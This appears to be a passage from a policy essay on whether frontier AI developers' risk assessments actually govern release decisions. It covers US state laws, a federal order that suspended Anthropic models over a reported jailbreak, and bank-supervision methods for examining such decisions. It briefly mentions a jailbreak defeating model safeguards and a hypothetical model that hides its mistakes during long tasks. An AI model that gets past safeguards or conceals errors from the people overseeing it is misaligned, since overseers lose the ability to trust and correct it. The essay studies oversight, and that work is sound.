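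A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries are confidential, though an earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Legislators also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The state therefore learns something about the risks of models that the public may never see, but the developer does not have to explain why it decided to go ahead.

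From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services is due to report annually on safety incidents and the Attorney General on whistleblowers. These anonymised reports will be the first official accounts of how the law is working. A penalty would require a civil action, which would normally be public, but an inquiry that ended without a lawsuit might never be disclosed.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York came closer to banning unsafe releases. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The State Senate's text of the bill also required a detailed procedure for testing whether a model posed such a risk.

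The Act no longer contains the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the weaker duties to pressure from the technology industry. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original article with one that largely copies California's law.

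Under the one remaining prohibition, section 1428, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details. A developer that failed to file it would face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The developer in the example could comply with section 1428 by filing the statement and paying its share, and still release the model.

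New York's law differs from California's in small ways that mostly favour the regulator. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, including the review of assessments before deployment or extensive internal use. The state must agree to any alternative schedule for reports on internal use. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

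New York also created an office to administer the law within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office may write rules and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to ask developers how an assessment affected a decision, which others in the department already know how to ask insurers. It could not easily use a reporting rule to forbid a release. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has had nothing to enforce.

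### Washington's voluntary framework and the June order

The federal government began with a weaker measure than either state law. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

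The framework is voluntary, so a developer cannot breach it, and the order sets no requirements for a developer's own risk assessment. The government does its own assessment, but under the order that assessment has no consequence for the release.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department stopped two models by other means. It sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

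Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and found that other public models could expose them too. Before the launch, the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and no tester had found a method that worked universally. Anthropic had warned at launch that somebody would probably find one eventually.

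On this account, the government and Anthropic may have agreed about the facts and disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. Anthropic had allowed for narrow jailbreaks in its assessment and concluded that the safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market, which is a form of the marginal-risk argument. A government need not accept that argument, since it is responsible for the total risk from all the models.

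Anthropic objected that the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. If no model can resist every jailbreak, as Anthropic claimed, a rule that a single narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would apply to every model, however carefully its developer had assessed it. But Anthropic was describing evidence that the government had given it only verbally, and officials may have known more.

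The government did not publish the order or its reasons, so outsiders cannot check them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately send a company a letter saying that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but never this broadly. Export controls also fitted the problem badly. They work by nationality, so the order's terms left American citizens free to use a model whose safeguards the government distrusted.

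The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards. The government's finding therefore seems to have changed the company's behavior more visibly than many developers' own findings have changed theirs.

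The order also affected OpenAI, which had not received one. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners first instead of launching it openly as planned. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the June order made the voluntary framework voluntary in name only. It adds that the administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same view in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

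Anthropic still argues, as it did in its statement on the order, for a legal power to block unsafe models, provided that the process is transparent and grounded in technical facts. Without such a process, a developer has to predict the government's reaction as well as assess its model, and may become less willing to publish a warning like Anthropic's that someone will probably break its safeguards one day.

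### How close these duties come to "govern"

Each kind of duty covers a different part of the earlier definition, which concerns when the assessment is done, whether it reaches the people who decide, whether it can change their decision, and whether they record their reasons for departing from it.

| Duty | Where it exists | What a breach takes | What it adds towards governing |
|---|---|---|---|
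| Have an assessment | EU code; California; New York from 2027 | Releasing a model without the required report | An assessment exists by release day |
| Consider it | EU code; California and New York, through the company's own framework | Skipping the review that the company described | The findings reach the people who decide |
| Follow it | EU code, against the company's own criteria; California and New York, against its own framework | Going ahead when those criteria or rules forbid it | A different finding changes the choice, if the company wrote a rule to that effect |
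| Do not release | EU power to restrict a model; US export-control order | Defying the authority | Nothing directly, since the authority's finding decides |

A duty to have an assessment would have addressed only one weakness of OpenAI's GPT-4o launch, the late system card. California now requires developers of models above its computing threshold to publish summaries of their assessments before or at deployment. But all these laws would still allow a company to set a launch date first and fit the tests around it.

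A ban on unsafe release differs in kind from a duty to follow an assessment. Had New York's original ban survived, a developer that tested nothing and happened to release a harmless model would have complied with the ban, though not with the testing rules beside it. A developer might have breached the ban by missing a danger, even if it had assessed its model carefully and acted on every finding. Such a ban gives a company a reason to look for dangers, because it can be liable for those it misses. The EU code's bar depends on the company's own determination, so a company can avoid it by determining that the risk is acceptable. Assessors therefore still face the pressure that Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic, though the AI Office can now question the result.

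The duties to consider an assessment and to follow it support a use test best when they apply together. If officers only have to consider the assessment, they can read a bad finding and proceed, as the leaders in the example did. A duty just to follow it covers only dangers that the company's rules anticipated, so it would not have led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview.

Only the EU code requires a company to explain a particular decision to proceed. American state laws require reasons when a company changes its framework or redacts a document, but not when it releases a model against its assessors' advice. A California prosecutor who suspected a company had misled the public about how it reached a decision would therefore need internal messages or a whistleblower. The best evidence might be the explanation of the same decision that the company had sent to the AI Office in Brussels.

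## How a supervisor could check

The explanation a company sends to Brussels is its own account of its decision, so someone still has to check whether it is accurate. European bank and insurance supervisors have described in some detail how they do this, and many of their methods would work for AI developers with little change.

### Minutes, interviews and refused loans

*Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/019* (2014), from the EU's insurance and pensions authority, EIOPA, advises national supervisors to consider interviewing an insurer's directors to see whether they understand the model behind the firm's capital requirement. If the insurer offers a training handbook as proof, supervisors can still ask detailed questions of the people who took the course. Supervisors can also look at which reports the directors have asked for, and ask them to explain those reports and how they have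 changed over time.

EIOPA also suggests reading the minutes of boards and committees to see how they discussed the model's results. Where the minutes assign a task, supervisors may check that somebody carried it out. This check takes little effort and is probably the most revealing, because minutes can record that a committee noted a risk and asked for better monitoring even if nobody set the monitoring up. An examiner can find out whether it exists. EIOPA regards it as good practice for a firm to record why a significant decision departed from what the model indicated, and what other information led to it.

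The European Union (2022) put the banking version into law in Regulation 2022/439, which has a chapter on the use test. When a bank first applies for the IRB approach, the supervisor must review its policies, committee minutes, rules on who may approve loans, risk reports and internal audit findings. The supervisor must also question staff and senior managers, in person or in writing, and examine overrides and the reasons for them. It may also examine pricing policies, budgets and the pay committee's minutes. In later reviews, the supervisor may choose among all these methods.

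The regulation also directs examiners to the bank's data on applications it refused. The equivalent at an AI developer is its files on features it dropped, permissions it denied to an internal model and launches it postponed. Someone who examines only released models would miss these decisions. Examiners must also ask why some loans have no rating. At an AI company, this would mean looking for uses that no assessment covered, such as the contractor chats that Anthropic ran without its bioweapon filters.

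A supervisor verifies that a bank has the required three years' experience with its rating system by checking that the bank used the system in lending decisions and has monitoring, validation and audit reports for those years. An AI developer could hardly show three years with one system, since Anthropic alone put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Counting decisions would work better. A developer might, for example, have to show that a new test had informed ten internal decisions before it could rely on that test to justify a public release. Extending the IRB approach to a very different kind of loan can require fresh experience, and similarly, a long record of assessing biological weapons risks would not count as experience with hacking risks.

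### What the ECB found

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, and in 2016 it began checking whether regulators were right to trust the banks' models. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) covers 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which ran from 2017 to 2019 according to a later ECB summary (2021). The review produced more than 5,800 findings, about 30 per cent of them severe.

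The on-site teams mostly examined whether the models measured risk correctly. At 55 banks, the ECB used documents, a questionnaire and short visits to check how the banks used their credit models, along with other general matters such as governance. It found more departures from its expectations on model use than on any other general topic, 132 out of 639. Two-thirds of the banks left their models' estimates out of some internal processes, most often debt collection and early warning of trouble.

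Yet of the ECB's 45 formal findings of non-compliance on these general topics, at most four concerned whether banks used their estimates. One reason is that the rules only encouraged banks to use them in some processes, so a bank that didn't was not breaking the rules. Only formal findings led to binding orders, and the ECB issued recommendations for the other departures. An AI supervisor who wants to issue binding orders would need a list of decisions in which developers must use their risk assessments.

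The largest corrections came from checking accuracy. The ECB estimated that its restrictions on models, together with the model changes it approved, would raise risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12 per cent, across the models it had inspected. It also thought, but could not demonstrate, that requirements such as governance and use generally explained less of the unjustified variation between banks than modelling choices did. So a supervisor who checked only use would probably miss the larger problem. The project took about five years, long enough for an AI company to go through many generations of models.

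The ECB (2025) has since said it will gradually increase the number of investigations it starts on its own initiative, alongside those that banks trigger by asking to change a model. An AI supervisor should probably do the same from the start. If inspections begin only when a company announces a release, the company decides what the supervisor sees, and a model that stays internal is never inspected.

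Inspections can turn into box-ticking. EIOPA seems to have worried about this, since it gives examples of good and bad practice but warns insurers against building a checklist "that they blindly abide to". Examiners can fall into the same habit. The ECB gave its inspection teams common tools so that similar faults would produce similar findings, which is fair to the banks, but firms can prepare for uniform questions. A sensible compromise is to ask fixed questions about randomly chosen decisions. A company can polish the minutes of a launch it knows an examiner will ask about, but would struggle to do so for every permission it grants in a year.

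### Examining one release

Take an invented release, with dates that an examiner might find in the files:

- 2 March: the sales team promises a large customer access on 30 April.
- 23 March: safety testing begins.
- 9 April: a tester reports that a known trick gets past the misuse filter in one attempt in 20. The company's limit is one in 100.
- 21 April: engineers have retrained the filter, and a new test gives one success in 150.
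- 28 April: two officers read a summary and approve the release.
- 30 April: the model goes on sale.

The company would present this as a model case, and it may be one. The approval came after the tests, and a bad result led to a better filter. The examiner has to find out how much of this would have happened without the tests.

A supervisor could first establish dates from records made at the time for other purposes, such as contracts, test logs and requests for computing power. Under Regulation 2022/439, each document about a bank's rating system should name its author, reviewer and approver, and show its dates, version number and history of changes. With similar records from an AI developer, the examiner would notice that the sales promise came three weeks before testing. This isn't damning if the contract let the company deliver late without penalty, but if the penalty was heavy, the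 company had largely committed itself on 2 March.

The examiner then works backwards from the approval, checking whether the claims in the summary the officers read can be traced to real results. Suppose the summary gives the success rate as one in 150, and the log shows two successes in 300 attempts. If the true rate were still one in 100, so that the filter only just met the limit, 300 attempts would produce two or fewer successes about 42 per cent of the time. The officers saw a figure that looked comfortably inside the limit, but nobody had told them how weak the evidence was that the filter met it. The examiner should also check whether the second test used the same trick as the first or an easier set of prompts.

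Working backwards can't reveal what the summary left out. Financial auditors can find invented sales by tracing entries in the accounts back to invoices, but to find missing sales they have to start with the invoices. The examiner therefore also picks a few adverse findings from the testers' own logs and follows them forwards. The report of 9 April leads to a retrained filter, so that finding had an effect. Another tester might have written on 15 April that the model hid its mistakes during long tasks. If that note went only to a team channel, the assessment failed to reach the people deciding, however good the summary was.

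The examiner then looks for overrides. The file contains no decision against the testers' advice, so the examiner asks the testers whether any of them had recommended a delay. Changes to the limit or the tests between 9 and 28 April also count as overrides, since bank supervisors look for altered inputs too. For a series of small changes, EIOPA's rule for insurers is useful. Insurers report minor changes to their models at least quarterly, and they normally measure the combined effect against the last version the supervisor approved. Under a similar rule, a developer that loosened a limit slightly before each of four releases would have to report the total change.

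The most informative step is an interview that has to take place before testing starts. In early March, the examiner asks the two officers separately what results would make them delay, restrict or cancel the release, and how likely they think each result is. An officer who names only absurd results, such as the model announcing a plan to exterminate humanity, is effectively saying that the tests won't affect the release. One who names three realistic results, with chances of 5, 3 and 2 per cent, sees at most a 10 per cent chance that the assessment will change the release. The examiner can later compare these answers with what the officers did.

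A company that doesn't want outsiders to hold such a note could keep it and hand over a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. If anyone later changed a word, the text would no longer match the code.

In the example, retraining the filter fitted into the schedule, so nobody learned whether the officers would have delayed the launch. The examiner should ask what the company planned to do on 28 April if the filter failed again. Good evidence would be a draft email to the customer about a possible delay, or an earlier model that the company had kept ready, as OpenAI reportedly did for GPT-4o.

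### Why eight releases prove little

A supervisor can't tell from the release record alone whether a company's risk assessments govern its decisions. A company that has never held back a model may be ignoring its assessments, but a company that takes them seriously will also release most of its models, because most will pass.

Suppose a developer's risk assessments do govern its decisions and lead it to restrict one release in ten, as the officer forecasts. The chance of n releases in a row without a restriction is then 0.9ⁿ. For eight releases this is 43 per cent, so a record with no restrictions would not be unusual. The chance falls below 5 per cent only at the 29th release. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite a pace of about one major model release every 110 days. At that pace, one developer would take almost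 nine years to make 29 releases.

The comparison also needs a restriction rate for a company whose assessments don't affect its release decisions. Such a company might still restrict one release in a hundred for other reasons and attribute the restriction to safety. A supervisor who starts with even odds on the two possibilities can then calculate from a company's record how likely it is that its assessments govern its releases.

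| Record | Chance if the assessment governs | Chance if it is decorative | Resulting probability that it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 releases, none restricted | 43% | 92% | 32% |
| 8 releases, one restricted | 38% | 7% | 84% |
| 29 releases, none restricted | 5% | 75% | 6% |

Eight releases without a restriction lower the probability that a company's risk assessments govern its decisions from 50 to 32 per cent, which is not enough to accuse the company. If a governing assessment would restrict only one release in twenty, the probability would fall only to 42 per cent, and the supervisor would learn almost nothing from the record. One restriction changes the probability much more, but only if companies whose assessments are decorative rarely restrict anything. Companies also hold products back because computing power is short or a customer has complained. If a company with decorative assessments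 restricted one release in twenty for such reasons and called it safety, one restriction in eight releases would raise the probability only to 58 per cent. The examiner therefore has to trace each restriction to a finding in the assessment before counting it.

These calculations are based on each release having the same, independent chance of being restricted. But models are becoming more capable, so an assessment that governs release decisions should restrict more models over time, and an unbroken run of unrestricted releases becomes more suspicious the longer it lasts.

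Releases are too rare to provide enough evidence, so a supervisor has to sample decisions that companies make more often, such as changing a filter, widening internal access, or letting a model run unattended. Assessments can also be expected to change these decisions more often, because they are easier to change. For example, an assessment that governs decisions might change one in five of them, and one that doesn't might change one in fifty. If the supervisor starts with a 50 per cent probability that the assessment governs, finding no changes in twenty decisions would lower it to under 2 per cent, and finding four would raise it to over 99 per cent. A supervisor could collect twenty of these decisions in a few months.

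The sample would be weaker evidence than its size suggests. Twenty decisions about one model may all follow from a single meeting, and so amount to one or two observations. A company that knew its decisions would be sampled could also make trivial changes to raise its score. The examiner would need to spread the sample over several models and teams, and ignore trivial changes.

Adverse findings are even more informative. Suppose a company whose assessment governs its releases acts on four in five bad findings, while a company whose assessment is for show acts on one in ten. A single bad finding that a company doesn't act on is then about as strong a sign that its assessment is for show as 16 clean releases in a row. This assumes that testers write bad findings down, so the examiner should also look into teams that never report any.

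### Who could do it

A supervisor would need to be able to see internal records, understand AI tests and report bad news without being punished. No existing body fully meets these requirements.

#### Internal audit

Large companies already have staff who check the company's own controls and report to the board. Gomez and colleagues apply this idea to AI developers and distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of governance, which covers release approvals, escalation and controls on overrides. They judge that governance audits cost least, disrupt development least and stay valid longest, whereas model audits need scarce specialists and go out of date as attackers find new techniques. The use test is mostly a governance audit, so it should be among the cheaper checks a developer could add.

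Auditors' independence is harder to secure. In EU banks, auditors must review the credit approval process every year, and their pay can't depend on making loans. At an AI company, an auditor who holds shares has a financial interest in every launch, regardless of whom they report to. Gomez and colleagues consider a mixed arrangement in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. This would add skills and some independence, but the company would still choose the specialists.

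#### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Anthropic has promised to commission a third party, roughly once a year, to review whether it kept its policy's main procedural commitments. Under the policy, this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the officers signed the risk report and that the board received it, but never ask whether the report changed anything. Charles Haddon-Cave criticized the audits of safety cases on the same grounds after the loss of the Nimrod.

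A narrow review is more objective, because two reviewers will usually agree on whether a report was late but may never agree on whether the officers took it seriously. Anthropic could keep most of that objectivity by asking the same reviewer to pick three adverse findings and report what happened to each. The reviewer could start from other provisions of the policy, under which at least 200 employees receive the full risk report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on the breach reports.

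The policy also provides for outside review of the risk reports. Reviewers comment on a report's information, reasoning and redactions, any disagreements, and ways to reduce risk, but their topics don't include whether the report influenced a decision. They get the report within a week of its submission to the board, by which time the officers have normally approved it, though Anthropic says it will try to complete the reviews earlier. A full review is compulsory when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and is so heavily redacted that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic determined in November that it had met the threshold, so the next report may fall under this rule. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require a review, public or private, of any report or part of one.

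METR had the deepest access of any outside group described so far, but it mostly checked whether the company's judgements were right, which is validation. Extending that access to approval messages and committee minutes would allow a use test, but it would also raise the old problem of redaction.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to engage external evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* specifies that at least one should publish a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, evaluators would be barred from financial ties to the company, and a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Assignment would fix a weakness in the present arrangements. But the proposal, as described, only has the evaluator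 review documents, so the law would need another clause requiring someone to review release decisions.

#### State agencies

Of those on this list, only a public authority can compel answers, but staffing limits what it can check. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, and the ECB needed 200 inspections to cover 65 banks whose business its inspectors already understood.

A supervisor's capacity matters even more where the law sets a deadline for its evaluations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed US framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal AI testing body, would have to evaluate models before release. The Center could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished in time. As the paper points out, such a requirement constrains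 developers only in proportion to the agency's capacity.

The paper also suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster than a new industry of private assessors. This seems right for a use test too. Two surprise inspections a year at each lab would make ten, and an inspection that traces a handful of findings needs far fewer people than testing a model from scratch, so the programme would be modest by banking standards.

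#### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI models. In the essay, he also gave outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. In November, his proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) included evaluators inside labs.

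Resident evaluators, unlike periodic reviewers, are present before the decision. They can ask officers a month before a release what would stop it, and read draft findings before anyone softens them. They would also notice decisions that never reach a committee. But people who share an office with a product team for a year tend to see its deadlines as reasonable. Rotating evaluators every year or so would limit this problem, though some of what they had learned would be lost. Evaluators who stay at the company's invitation also have a reason to avoid offending it, which a legal right to stay would remove.

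| Who | When they would see a decision | What they could check best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Usually afterwards, with wide access | Overrides and findings traced forwards | Employees, perhaps with shares |
| Anthropic's yearly procedural review | Up to a year later | Dates, signatures and required steps | Leaves out outcomes by design |
| METR's reviews in 2026 | Mostly afterwards | Whether the estimate is right | Company controls access and redactions |
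| State agency | When it asks, or when a filing arrives | Anything it has the power to demand | Few staff |
| Resident evaluators | Before and during | What the officers said beforehand | May adopt the company's outlook |

These groups would work better together. Residents could record the officers' answers before testing, and internal audit could do the routine tracing. A state agency would choose which decisions to review, repeat some of the tracing and protect the residents from removal. The agency's part matters most, because a company that chose the decisions itself could pick ones that would pass almost any test.

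### Staged records and lost candour

Once a company knows that examiners read its minutes, it will write them to satisfy examiners. A committee can spend ten minutes on a release it has already approved informally and still record two pages of searching questions. Bank staff have had many years to learn what supervisors like to read, and there is no reason to think AI companies would learn more slowly.

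The possibility that a developer stages its records is a serious objection to relying on documents, but staging has limits. An invented debate in the minutes also has to agree with the calendar, the test logs, the messages between engineers and the memories of people who have since left. The examiner can pick a decision from eight months ago that nobody thought important at the time. Staging a good process also often means carrying out part of it. If officers must read a finding and write a plausible reason for going ahead, they have to consider the finding, and some will change their minds while looking for the reason.

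A company could also stage a safety decision by announcing a feature it never expected to ship, then withdrawing it "on safety grounds" to get credit for caution. Restrictions that cost the company a lot of money are difficult to fake, so the examiner can ask how many engineers worked on the feature and whether customers had signed up for it.

The worry about candour seems to me harder to answer than the worry about staging.

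Testers write bluntly to each other because they expect only colleagues to read their messages. If a regulator, a court or a journalist might see a message, a careful tester will call instead, and a lawyer may advise the whole team to do the same. The company would then lose the warnings along with the records, and the test would make its decisions worse.

An examiner can read everything in confidence and publish only a verdict, which discourages candour less than a rule that puts internal messages on a public website. The company can also show the examiner evidence that it would redact for METR. But the public has to trust the examiner, so a second authority should be able to repeat a sample of the checks.

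Supervisors can also influence whether companies record frank objections. The Basel Committee treats objections as a sign that people take the estimates seriously, and if supervisors do the same, managers have a reason to want them in the file. Objections will disappear if supervisors treat each one as a potential violation. This approach works only if supervisors maintain it after an accident, when a message that predicted the trouble will look like proof of negligence. The law could help by penalising a company for ignoring a warning without giving reasons, but not for having received one.

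Outside scrutiny can also bring facts to light, as when Anthropic came across its fourth break-in while collecting material for METR.

Staff will still discuss some decisions off the record. Interviews before testing are the best protection against this, because they don't depend on what staff later choose to write down. If an officer said in March that a filter failing more than once in 100 attempts would delay the launch, and the launch went ahead in May despite a higher failure rate, the officer has to explain why, even if the developer has no written record of the decision.
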